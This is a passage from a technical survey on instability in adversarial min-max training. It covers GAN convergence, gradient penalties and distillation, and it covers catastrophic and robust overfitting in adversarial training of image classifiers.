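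Estimating payoffs from a finite number of games adds another error. With 100 games per pairing and payoffs of 1 and −1, the standard error can reach 0.1, which can hide a small advantage or shift the equilibrium mixture. The final mixture must also be available after training, either as a stored population or as a single network that imitates it. A network that imitates the mixture only approximates it, so the network's exploitability needs a separate test against a new opponent. The same problems arise with populations of language models that train as attackers and defenders.

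## Instability and its control in GAN training

In a GAN, the generator G is the learner and the discriminator D is the adversary. The generator turns random noise z into an image G(z). The discriminator gives every image s a score D(s), which is high if the image looks generated and low if it looks real. With generator weights θ and discriminator weights ψ, the zero-sum loss is

$$L(\theta,\psi) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[f(D_\psi(G_\theta(z)))\big] + \mathbb{E}_s\big[f(-D_\psi(s))\big], \qquad f(t) = -\log(1+e^{-t}).$$

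If both networks could represent any function, the only Nash equilibrium would pair a generator that reproduces the data distribution with a discriminator that scores every real image zero.

Training can miss this point by oscillating. The generator produces one kind of image until the discriminator learns to reject it, then switches to another. The output of a small GAN trained by Mescheder and colleagues jumped between eight clusters in this way.

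Mode collapse is a different failure, in which the generator produces only a few of the kinds of image in the data. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the loss itself. The discriminator only has to separate real images from generated ones, and a single boundary is often enough. The generator can then lower its loss by moving all its images just across that boundary, and the loss does not reward it for spreading them out. The paper cites a proof by Sun and co-workers that this loss has exponentially many bad local minima, so training can settle into mode collapse as well as pass through it during a cycle.

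Training can also stall because the discriminator D is too good. The generator's gradient contains the factor f′(t) = 1/(1 + eᵗ), where t is the score of a generated image. This factor is ½ at t = 0 but only 0.000045 at t = 10, when the discriminator is almost certain the image is fake. With the non-saturating loss, the generator instead minimizes log(1 + eᵗ), whose derivative at t = 10 is almost 1. But the gradient also contains the slope of D with respect to the image, and changing the function applied to the score doesn't help where D is flat. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) points out that the generator can't discover real data in regions where that slope vanishes.

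### The Dirac-GAN

In *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin reduced a GAN to two parameters. All the real data lie at the number 0. The generator always outputs the number θ, and the discriminator is linear, with D(s) = ψs. The loss becomes

$$L(\theta,\psi) = f(\psi\theta) + f(0),$$

and the GDA flow is

$$\dot\theta = -\psi f'(\psi\theta), \qquad \dot\psi = \theta f'(\psi\theta).$$

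In continuous time, θ² + ψ² stays constant, as x² + y² does for the objective xy, so the players circle the solution at θ = ψ = 0. The Jacobian at the solution has eigenvalues ±f′(0)i, which equal ±0.5i here. Simultaneous steps spiral outward, and alternating steps keep circling.

If θ is positive, the discriminator raises ψ, and the generator responds by lowering θ. When θ reaches 0, the generator matches the data exactly, but the discriminator's slope ψ is at its steepest and pushes θ on to negative values. The discriminator has no gradient to bring ψ back to 0 at that moment, because every ψ gives the same loss when θ = 0. A faster discriminator doesn't help, because away from θ = 0 it can always gain by making its slope steeper. It therefore has no best response, and the two time-scale update rule failed to converge in the paper's tests.

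Images fill only a thin surface in the space of all possible pixel values. Even if the generator reproduces the data perfectly, nothing forces the discriminator's slope at right angles to that surface to flatten, and the slope pushes the generator away from the data. Nagarajan and Kolter had proved local convergence for data that spread through the whole space, where this can't happen.

### A penalty on the discriminator's slope

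The R1 penalty gives the discriminator a reason to flatten. It subtracts the following term from the discriminator's objective:

$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\,\|\nabla_s D_\psi(s)\|^2,$$

where the average covers real images only. The penalty is zero-centered, meaning that it pulls the slope toward zero. In the Dirac-GAN, the slope is ψ, so the penalty is γψ²/2 and adds −γψ to the discriminator's motion. The Jacobian at the solution and its eigenvalues become

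$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -\tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & -\gamma \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda = -\frac{\gamma}{2} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4} - \frac14}.$$

Any positive γ moves both eigenvalues to the left of the imaginary axis. At γ = 0.2 they are about −0.1 ± 0.49i, so the flow spirals inward, and simultaneous GDA converges for step sizes below 0.8. At γ = 1 both equal −0.5 and the flow no longer rotates. Raising γ further slows training because the discriminator's slope stays so small that it barely moves the generator. At γ = 10, one eigenvalue is only −0.025.

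The same paper proves that GDA with R1 converges locally for general GANs. The theorem assumes that the generator can match the data exactly, that the discriminator can detect any small deviation from the data, and that training starts close to the solution with a small enough step size. R2, the same penalty applied to generated images, has the same guarantee. In the experiments, unregularized training quickly led to mode collapse on images, while R1 allowed stable training on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and on faces at 1024 × 1024 pixels.

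Limiting the discriminator's slope does not guarantee convergence. The Wasserstein GAN (WGAN) replaces f(t) with t and limits the slope. For the Dirac-GAN, this gives the earlier game xy with y between −1 and 1, on which GDA keeps circling. WGAN-GP, a popular variant, penalizes slopes that differ from 1. It doesn't converge on the Dirac-GAN either, because the penalty favors a nonzero slope even when the generator is already correct. Both methods have nevertheless produced good images.

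### Trajectories of trained GANs

In *Limiting Behaviors of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization via Continuous-Time Systems* (2022), Grimmer, Lu and colleagues found the same behavior in a GAN trained on CIFAR-10. Their generator adds a learned vector g to random noise, and their discriminator is a logistic function with weights d. With a step size of 0.2 and batches of ten images, simultaneous GDA spiraled outward, alternating GDA settled into a cycle, and extragradient converged.

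They then penalized the squared lengths of g and d with strength α. As α increased, the outward spiral of simultaneous GDA became an attracting cycle, which then shrank to a single point at some α between 0.4 and 0.6. Damping that is much too weak to stop the oscillation can therefore still shrink it. This GAN can only shift noise, so the results apply to the training dynamics and not to image quality.

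In *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) looked for rotation in GANs that produce images. They drew a straight line from the initial weights to the best weights of the run and measured the angle between this line and the joint gradient of both players. If the end point only attracts, the cosine of the angle switches sign at that point. If training only rotates around the end point, the gradient is at right angles to the line except near the end point, where the cosine has a bump. On MNIST and CIFAR10, they found both a sign switch and a bump, for the non-saturating loss and for WGAN-GP. The Jacobian also had eigenvalues with large imaginary parts.

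They also computed the largest eigenvalues of each player's own second-derivative matrix. The generator was always at a saddle of its loss, never a local minimum, so it could have lowered its loss if the discriminator had stayed fixed. The generators scored well even though these points are not local Nash points.

A point where only the generator is at a saddle can still be a solution of the sequential game, as the earlier loss −x² + 4xy − y² shows. On CIFAR10 with the non-saturating loss, however, the discriminator was also at a saddle and could have improved with a small move of its own, so the point was neither a local Nash point nor a solution of the sequential game. One clearly negative eigenvalue rules out a local Nash point, but a partial list of eigenvalues can't prove that a point is stable. Some end points were unstable, though their image quality was similar.

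### Spectral normalization, relativistic losses and averaging

Spectral normalization divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Each linear layer then stretches distances by at most a factor of 1. With ordinary activation functions, the same bound holds for the whole network, which limits how abruptly the discriminator's score can change between images. Unlike R1, spectral normalization doesn't push the slope toward zero at the solution. In the Dirac-GAN, a limit of 1 on |ψ| has no effect near the origin, so the players still circle there.

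Relativistic losses address mode collapse. The relativistic pairing loss, which Jolicoeur-Martineau introduced in 2018, scores each generated image against a real one:

$$L(\theta,\psi) = \mathbb{E}_{z,s}\big[f\big(D_\psi(G_\theta(z)) - D_\psi(s)\big)\big].$$

Moving every generated image across one shared boundary is no longer enough, because each one has to compare well with real images of every kind. According to Huang and colleagues, Sun and co-workers proved that this loss has no local minima that correspond to missing modes. But the absence of such minima doesn't ensure that GDA reaches the solution. In the Dirac-GAN, the real image's score is always 0, so the relativistic loss is f(ψθ), which differs from the original loss only by a constant. The players therefore circle exactly as before, and the loss still needs a gradient penalty.

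Taking a moving average of the generator's weights smooths out any remaining oscillation but does not stop it, so the averaged generator can be good even while the game keeps cycling.

### BigGAN and the comparison of losses

Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, trained BigGAN on ImageNet and raised the best Inception Score from 52.5 to 166.5. They used spectral normalization, two discriminator steps per generator step and a moving average of the generator's weights. The smaller model they started from was stable for a million iterations. Making the batches eight times as large raised the Inception Score by 46%, but training collapsed after 732,000 iterations. The wider final version collapsed after about 165,000 iterations on average. For models that collapsed, they reported scores from checkpoints saved shortly before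 the collapse.

In a few generator layers, the largest singular value kept growing and exploded when training collapsed. Limiting it prevented the explosion, but training still collapsed, so the explosion was not the only cause. The R1 penalty did prevent the collapse, but it reduced the Inception Score by 45% with γ = 10 and by 20% with γ = 1, the weakest penalty that avoided a sudden collapse.

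The discriminator had also memorized its training data. It classified more than 98% of training images correctly but only 50% to 55% of validation images, which is close to chance. This failure to generalize may contribute to the instability, since models trained on a dataset of 292 million images remained stable for hundreds of thousands of iterations. But memorization alone can't explain the collapse, because the discriminator memorized its data under every regularization method tested, including those that kept training stable.

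*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach et al., 2017) compared seven GAN losses on four datasets, using the same architecture and a random hyperparameter search for each. Reproducing the study takes nearly seven GPU-years. Most losses reached similar scores with enough tuning and restarts, and none consistently beat the non-saturating loss. Differences between published scores could therefore come from larger tuning budgets rather than better losses. The study predates R1 and the relativistic pairing loss, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from either.

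### R3GAN

Huang and colleagues built R3GAN by combining the relativistic pairing loss with both the R1 and R2 penalties. They prove that the pairing loss with either one converges locally, under assumptions similar to those for the original GAN loss. As in the Dirac-GAN, all eigenvalues of the Jacobian at the solution have negative real parts.

The parts of the loss were tested on StackedMNIST, which has 1,000 equally common kinds of image. The last column gives the KL divergence between the generator's mix of kinds and the true mix, where lower is better.

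| Loss | Kinds of image produced | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Original GAN loss + R1 | diverged | – |
| Relativistic pairing + R1 | diverged | – |
| Original GAN loss + R1 + R2 | 693 | 0.927 |
| Relativistic pairing + R1 + R2 | 1,000 | 0.078 |

The table shows that divergence and mode collapse are separate failures. Adding R2 stopped the divergence, and the pairing loss then stopped the mode collapse. The theorem that R1 alone is enough for convergence applies only near the solution, and training with R1 alone diverged for every γ tested between 0.1 and 100. Early in training, generated images are far from real ones, so a penalty on real images does little to limit the discriminator's slope on generated images, and that slope exploded.

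Their ablation on FFHQ, a dataset of faces, starts from StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN with many special techniques. Scores are Fréchet Inception Distances (FID), so lower is better:

| Version, at 256 × 256 pixels | FID |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 7.52 |
| Without its special techniques | 12.46 |
| With the new loss | 11.65 |
| With a modernized residual network | 9.95 |
| With wider, grouped convolutions | 7.05 |

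The new loss accounts for 0.8 of the 5.4 points gained after the simplification, and the architecture for the rest. Huang and colleagues argue that the stable loss made the new architecture possible. The ablation doesn't settle this, because it adds the loss first and never combines the new architecture with the old loss.

After longer training with tuned settings, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75 on these faces, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2. On ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, it reached 2.09 with one network evaluation, while EDM, a diffusion model, reached 2.23 with 79. R3GAN's recall, a measure of diversity, was 0.59, slightly below the roughly 0.63 of many diffusion models but above BigGAN-deep's 0.48.

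R3GAN removes many techniques but still depends on carefully chosen settings. The simplified networks use a small learning rate, no momentum and no normalization layers, and Huang and colleagues report that training often fails otherwise. They haven't tested R3GAN on ImageNet at higher resolutions or on large-scale text-to-image generation.

### Adversarial losses in few-step image generators

GAN losses are now also used to distill diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise over many steps. Distillation trains a student model to generate images in one or a few steps, and a discriminator helps keep those images sharp. *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation* (2026) describes GAN losses as widely used for this purpose. The discriminator is often a frozen copy of the diffusion model with small trainable layers on top.

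Most of these methods supplement the adversarial game with other losses or pre-training. The two-step method adds a loss that matches the distribution of the teacher's images. *ImageRAGTurbo* (2026) adds two auxiliary losses to stabilize training and improve quality. *Adversarial Distribution Matching for Diffusion Distillation Towards Efficient Image and Video Synthesis* (2025) first pre-trains the student on images from the teacher because one-step distillation is difficult. The student also starts from a pretrained model, so it begins much closer to a good generator than a GAN with random weights does. This makes local convergence results more likely to be relevant.

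*Towards One-step Causal Video Generation via Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2025) uses an older tool, the relativistic pairing loss, to make a video model's output after n steps match its output after n + 1. *AdvDMD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reuses the discriminator as a reward model for reinforcement learning.

In *ROAD*, Li, You and Huang (2026) tested whether a GAN loss alone could distill SDXL, a text-to-image diffusion model, into a one-step generator. Their discriminator passes images through a frozen vision encoder, mixes the features at random and scores them with a small trainable network. Training collapsed when this network was a plain Transformer. With spectral normalization and other limits on the Transformer's slope, the run reached an FID of 14.54, but then oscillated and slowly got worse.

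The decline looked like discriminator overfitting, but two standard forms of data augmentation, tried as a remedy, barely changed the best FID (14.46 and 14.38). Redrawing the random mixing every 5,000 steps lowered the best FID to 12.08. The proposed explanation for the decline is co-adaptation: under one fixed mixing, some differences between real and generated images have little effect on the scores, so the generator is slow to correct them.

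They also adapted R1 to a discriminator that outputs many scores per image. The usual version penalizes the slope of the average score, so steep slopes in opposite directions can cancel. If gᵢ is the gradient of score i, the two penalties are proportional to

$$\Big\|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_i\Big\|^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \|g_i\|^2.$$

For two scores with slopes 5 and −5, the first penalty is 0 and the second is 25. Switching to the second penalty lowered the best FID from 12.08 to 11.03, compared with 19.29 for the original SDXL model. On a second base model, SD3.5-M, the one-step generator again had the best FID but scored lower on human preference than some four-step competitors.

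### Good generators and unsolved games

If a generator matched the data exactly, no discriminator could tell its images from new real ones better than by chance, and L could not rise above −2 log 2, about −1.39. FID compares only the means and covariances of the features a pretrained classifier computes from the real and generated images, so it doesn't test whether a discriminator could tell them apart. As Lucic and colleagues note, a generator that merely stored the training images would get a perfect score.

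The good scores are much stronger evidence that training passes through useful generators than that it solves the min-max game. BigGAN's best models came from runs that later collapsed. Li, You and Huang evaluated their generator every 500 steps and kept the checkpoint with the best FID, so a 40,000-step run gives 80 checkpoints to choose from. R3GAN comes closest to a counterexample because it trains stably and has a convergence proof. But the proof applies only near a perfect generator, and a stable FID doesn't show that training came that close.

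The ROAD experiments come close to testing the generator against a new discriminator. Replacing the trained discriminator's random mixing with a fresh one reduced the gap between its scores for real and generated images from about 5 to about 0. That alone is weak evidence, since a network trained on one mixing shouldn't be expected to work on another. But the experiments also included new linear classifiers trained on the mixed features. From 2,500 steps on, these classifiers separated real from generated images better under a fresh mixing than under the one used in training. The generator had improved most on the features its own discriminator used, and a new discriminator could detect the differences that remained.

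## Adversarial training with an inner attack that is too weak

A GAN's discriminator keeps its weights from one update to the next, so it can lag behind the generator, and the two can circle each other. The adversary in adversarial training normally keeps nothing. For each training image s, it searches from scratch for a perturbation δ that changes no pixel by more than ε. Let L(θ, s + δ) be the loss of a classifier with weights θ on the perturbed image. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step

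$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_\delta L(\theta, s+\delta)\big)$$

N times, and then the weights take an ordinary descent step on the perturbed batch:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta, s+\delta).$$

Each attack step needs its own backpropagation, so a seven-step attack makes an update about eight times as expensive as in ordinary training.

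Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, explain why the adversary starts over. The maximum is inside the average over examples, so every image has its own maximization problem, and ordinary GDA with a single shared y doesn't apply. One exception, "free" adversarial training (Shafahi et al., 2019), repeats each batch several times, updates the weights and the perturbation from the same backpropagation, and carries the perturbation over to the next batch.

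In the standard adversarial training loop, the learner faces a fixed attack procedure, as in the analysis by Fiez, Jin, Netrapalli and Ratliff. PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the perturbation δ unchanged. Training therefore follows the gradient of the loss under the attack, and this loss equals the worst-case loss only if the attack finds the maximum.

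### Collapse under a one-step attack

The cheapest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size ε from δ = 0. Researchers had long dismissed it as too weak for training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, revived it by starting from a random perturbation. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR10 with ε = 8/255 and tested it against PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts:

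| Attack during training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from zero | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| One step of 8/255, random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| One step of 10/255, random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| One step of 16/255, random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues concluded that one random-start step is as effective as PGD. This is true compared with the 45.80% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for seven-step PGD, but the result in the last row, which uses the same modern training schedule, is 4.6 points better than the best one-step result.

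The networks that scored zero had been moderately robust earlier in training. Their accuracy under PGD then fell to zero within a couple of epochs, while they continued to resist FGSM. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. The collapse also happens on the training images, so it is a failure of the inner maximization rather than a failure to generalize to new images, as the name suggests. It's easy to detect with a five-step PGD attack on one training batch. When training was stopped at the first sign of collapse, the zero-start network had 38.86% accuracy under PGD, but only 71.14% on unaltered images.

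### Why one step stops working

Wong and colleagues thought random starts help by making the perturbations more varied, but an experiment by Andriushchenko and Flammarion ruled this out. FGSM from zero changes every pixel by exactly ε, up or down (unless its gradient is zero), and the worry was that the network might learn to resist only those extreme perturbations. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion forced ten-step PGD to use only such perturbations during training, robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD.

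They argue that a random start helps because it shortens the perturbation. With a step of 10/255 and clipping at 8/255, the root-mean-square change per pixel is about 7/255. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness reached 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for the random-start version and 36.35% for full-step FGSM, all with early stopping. The random start also only moves the collapse to larger ε or later epochs. It raised the largest workable ε from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was again zero. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that in longer runs it delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70.

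Shorter perturbations help because FGSM treats the loss as linear in the input. If the input gradient is constant throughout the permitted region, one full step finds the exact maximum. If the loss bends, the step can pass over the maximum, and training may do nothing to correct this. Suppose that δ is a single number between −1 and 1 and the loss is

$$\delta + w\,\delta(1-\delta),$$

where the learner controls w ≥ 0. The slope at δ = 0 is 1 + w, so FGSM always moves to δ = 1, where the loss is 1 for every w. But once w exceeds 1, the maximum lies inside the interval. At w = 8, it is about 2.53, at δ ≈ 0.56, and an attack with steps of 0.25 gets close to it. The loss under FGSM doesn't depend on w at all, so training against FGSM can't push w back down.

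In this example, the slope at δ = 1 is 1 − w, which has the opposite sign from the slope at zero once w exceeds 1. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this kind of change in real networks using gradient alignment, which is the average cosine between the input gradient at an image and the input gradient at a random point within the permitted distance of it. In their CIFAR10 run with ε = 8/255, the collapse came around epoch 23. Within an epoch, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05, test accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, and accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. The one-step attack had been good enough until then, since the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% above the loss under FGSM.

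The collapse also occurred in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, trained with ε = 10/255, so it doesn't require overparameterization. One filter had become an edge detector that amplifies small pixel noise, and its weights had grown much larger than the other filters' weights. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion couldn't trace the collapse to particular filters.

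Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty on misaligned gradients to the training loss:

$$\Omega = \mathbb{E}\big[\,1-\cos\big(\nabla_s L(\theta,s),\ \nabla_s L(\theta,s+\eta)\big)\big],$$

where η is random noise within the limit ε. FGSM with this penalty didn't collapse even at ε = 32/255, whereas two-step PGD without it did collapse at large ε. Differentiating the penalty requires a second backpropagation through the input gradient, which makes training about three times slower than with plain FGSM. Long runs with GradAlign still lost a little robustness on test images, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore treat the slower decline known as robust overfitting as a separate problem.

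On ImageNet, plain FGSM didn't collapse at ε = 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255, the random-start version collapsed after three epochs and plain FGSM did not, the reverse of what happened on CIFAR10. These runs weren't repeated with several random seeds because of the computing time.

### Recovery, warning signs and drift

A collapsed network can recover if training switches briefly to a stronger attack. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) trained a network with zero-start FGSM and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the network collapsed. The network collapsed several times but still ended up robust, while random-start training without these switches collapsed after about 15,000 batches.

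*SORA* (2026) sorts later remedies into three groups: more randomness in the attack, penalties on the network, and step sizes that adapt during training. One penalty targets training images whose loss falls when the attack tries to raise it, which *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls abnormal adversarial examples. A few of these examples appear before the collapse, and penalizing them prevented it with negligible overhead.

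Another account, in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026), compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a particular output, and describes both as overfitting to a trigger. This would help explain why the one-step network that Mądry and colleagues trained was more accurate on attacked images than on unaltered ones, since the perturbation itself can reveal the label. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that a collapsed network has lost nearly all the features it used for several classes at once. This loss could be a result of the collapse as easily as its cause.

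Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, measured the collapse every 25 to 100 batches. Over one stretch of 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The only cited warning was short: the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the preceding 200 to 300 batches. After the collapse, accuracy was still 86% under a three-step attack with steps of 2/255, so an attack used for monitoring can also be too weak to reveal the collapse.

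A moving average of the weights stayed at 44% to 46% throughout. Pan drew a line from these averaged weights to the collapsed ones and recomputed the FGSM attack at points along it. The training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while robustness fell by 69% to 77%. As with w in the one-variable example, there is almost no gradient to push the weights back. This measurement is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment, where FGSM accuracy jumped to 86.7%, because such a jump should come with a much lower training loss. The measurement also depends on recomputing the network's normalization statistics before each evaluation.

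Pan's remedy resets the weights to their moving average whenever validation accuracy under ten-step PGD drops sharply. The underlying method uses a one-step attack and penalizes differences between the network's outputs on unaltered and attacked images. Half its CIFAR10 runs collapsed without resets, and none did with them. With resets, accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks, averaged 50.45% over four seeds. But resetting fails for plain FGSM training, because the weights drift in a consistent direction and eventually move the average too. So a flat training loss may explain why the weights don't return, but something else must cause them to drift.

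### Several worst perturbations

Even when the attack finds a worst-case perturbation, training on it may raise the worst-case loss if other perturbations are equally damaging. The corollary that Mądry and colleagues drew from Danskin's theorem therefore does not hold.

*Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* illustrates the error that Latorre and colleagues refute with the loss xδ, where δ lies between −1 and 1 and the worst-case loss is |x|. At x = 0, every δ is a maximizer, and choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1. A gradient descent step to x = −0.1 then raises the worst-case loss from 0 to 0.1. However, x = 0 is already the minimum, so no step could have lowered the loss.

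With two weights, the same thing can happen even when improvement is possible. Suppose two perturbations of an image produce the same loss, and their loss gradients with respect to the weights are (2, 1) and (−1, 1). A step of size η against the first gradient lowers the first loss by 5η but raises the second by η, so the worst-case loss goes up. Moving in the direction (0, −1) would lower both.

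Latorre and colleagues find such a direction with a method called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). As *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes it, DDi collects several adversarial examples for the same input and combines their gradients gᵢ with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The steepest descent direction is minus the shortest such combination:

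$$d = -\sum_i a_i g_i, \qquad a = \arg\min_{a_i\ge 0,\ \sum_i a_i=1}\Big\|\sum_i a_i g_i\Big\|.$$

In the example, weights of 1/3 and 2/3 give the combination (0, 1). For the loss xδ at x = 0, the shortest combination is zero, so the learner stays at the minimum.

Exact ties with conflicting gradients are rare. Under the theorem's assumptions, the worst-case loss is differentiable at almost every setting of the weights, and wherever it is differentiable, all worst perturbations give the same gradient. Near-ties matter more in practice. If the second loss in the example starts 0.01 below the first, any step with η above 0.01 still raises the worst-case loss. Near-ties also seem common, since Cevher shows that attacks on the same image that start from different points end at clearly different perturbations with similar losses.

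On CIFAR10, in a setting the theory covers (no ReLU activations, batch normalization or momentum), DDi increased robustness faster than PGD early in training and was more stable. PGD training of networks with ReLU and batch normalization still performs better, and Latorre and colleagues acknowledge that current theory can't explain why. The counterexample refutes the usual justification for adversarial training, but nobody has shown that conflicting gradients are what limits it in practice.

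### Attacking the error instead of the loss

An attack can also reach the maximum of the wrong function. Adversarial training aims to reduce classification errors, but an error count has no useful gradient, so the learner and the attacker both use the cross-entropy loss instead. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that this substitution works only for the learner. Suitably scaled, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error, so the learner limits the error by lowering the bound, but the attacker can raise the bound without raising the error.

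In their example with ten classes, one perturbation gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one other class 0.09 and the rest 0.10 each. The classifier is still right, and its loss is 2.21. A second perturbation gives the correct class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51, so the classifier is wrong, but its loss is only 0.71. An adversary that maximizes cross-entropy chooses the first perturbation and misses the error. This can't happen with two classes, because the loss then rises whenever the wrong class becomes more probable.

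The proposed adversary maximizes the margin instead. If h_j is the network's score for class j and c is the correct class, it solves

$$\max_{j\ne c}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \big[h_j(s+\delta) - h_c(s+\delta)\big].$$

A positive value means that the classifier makes an error, so if the maximum isn't positive, no permitted perturbation causes an error. The algorithm, BETA (best targeted attack), runs a separate attack toward each wrong class and keeps the perturbation with the largest margin. The learner then lowers the cross-entropy on the perturbed input. The players optimize different functions, so the game is no longer zero-sum. The guarantee still depends on each attack finding a global maximum, which gradient steps on a deep network can't ensure.

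Robey and colleagues trained 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR10 with ε = 8/255 and compared the checkpoint that performed best on validation data with the last one. APGD is a version of PGD with automatic step sizes.

| Attack during training | Ten-step PGD: best | Ten-step PGD: last | APGD: best | APGD: last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-step PGD | 46.74% | 39.90% | 44.36% | 42.62% |
| Ten-step BETA | 45.67% | 45.39% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
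| Twenty-step BETA | 49.96% | 48.67% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

Ten-step BETA brought no gain at the best checkpoint but prevented most of the later decline. Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting is an artifact of the wrong attack objective. The experiment doesn't isolate the objective, because BETA attacks nine wrong classes and so computes about nine times as many gradients per example as PGD with the same number of steps. The size of the decline also depends on the attack used for testing. The PGD-trained network lost 6.8 points under ten-step PGD but only 1.7 under APGD, and its last checkpoint scored higher against APGD than against PGD, although APGD is supposed to be the stronger attack.

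When used to test trained networks, 30-step BETA came within 0.17 points of AutoAttack on nine leading robust models. An existing targeted version of APGD matched or slightly outperformed BETA on all nine, so the result supports targeted attacks in general more than BETA in particular.

In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora also have the adversary maximize a lower bound on the error, which they get by reflecting the learner's loss about the origin. For two-class problems with the logistic loss, this leaves the worst perturbation unchanged but gives the attack a stronger gradient. When the correct class leads by 5, the slope with respect to that lead has a magnitude of about 0.007 for the ordinary loss and 0.993 for the reflected loss. Using the reflected loss, they prove that the inner PGD attack converges for two-layer networks. They also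 bound the number of training steps when the data is linearly separable.

The learner's half of the argument is also open to dispute. Robey and colleagues cite work by Bao and co-workers and by Meunier and co-workers claiming that, for linear models, no convex loss is calibrated for adversarial error, meaning that minimizing the loss at each input need not minimize the error there. Awasthi and co-workers challenged that claim. If the original claim is right, replacing the adversary's objective solves only part of the problem, because the learner in BETA training still minimizes cross-entropy, which is convex in the network's scores.

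## Robust overfitting in adversarial training

Adversarial training can also go wrong while the attack remains effective. Robust error, the share of images that a network misclassifies under attack, may keep falling on the training images while it rises on test images. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) named this robust overfitting.

They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR10 against ten-step PGD with a limit of 8/255 per pixel. The learning rate started at 0.1 and dropped tenfold at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. Shortly after the first drop, robust test error reached its lowest value, 43.2%. By the end of training it had risen to 51.4%, although the error on unaltered test images had fallen slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%. Robust test error also rose late in training on three other datasets, including SVHN, which consists of photographs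 of house numbers:

| Dataset | Limit per pixel | Best robust test error | Final robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The ImageNet result is the least clear. Rice and colleagues got it by continuing to train a published model, and the final error fluctuated by about nine points. The error on unaltered images also rose, from 37.0% to 50.5%, so something besides robust overfitting may have gone wrong.

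### A failure of generalization

Let R be a network's error under the worst permitted perturbations, and R̂ its error under the attack used in training. Then

$$R_{\text{test}} = \hat R_{\text{train}} + \big(R_{\text{train}} - \hat R_{\text{train}}\big) + \big(R_{\text{test}} - R_{\text{train}}\big).$$

Robust test error is the sum of three terms: the error on training images under the training attack, the error on those images that this attack misses, and the gap in error between test and training images. Training lowers the first term. Catastrophic overfitting is a sudden growth in the second. In robust overfitting, the third term grows faster than the first one shrinks.

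Rice and colleagues used the same attack on training and test images, so if the attack had become too weak, the measured error would have fallen on both. They also trained with a one-step attack, using steps short enough to avoid catastrophic overfitting, and robust test error still rose from 53.7% to 59.8%. The decline in robust accuracy during training also appears under stronger attacks. In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) report that ordinary adversarial training of an 18-layer network reached 47.51% accuracy under AutoAttack but ended at 42.31%.

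Robust overfitting is therefore a failure of generalization, not of optimization. The learner lowers the worst-case loss on the training images, but past a certain point this makes the network worse on new images. Extragradient steps correct rotation and faster adversaries correct lag, but neither rotation nor lag is the problem here.

### Early stopping

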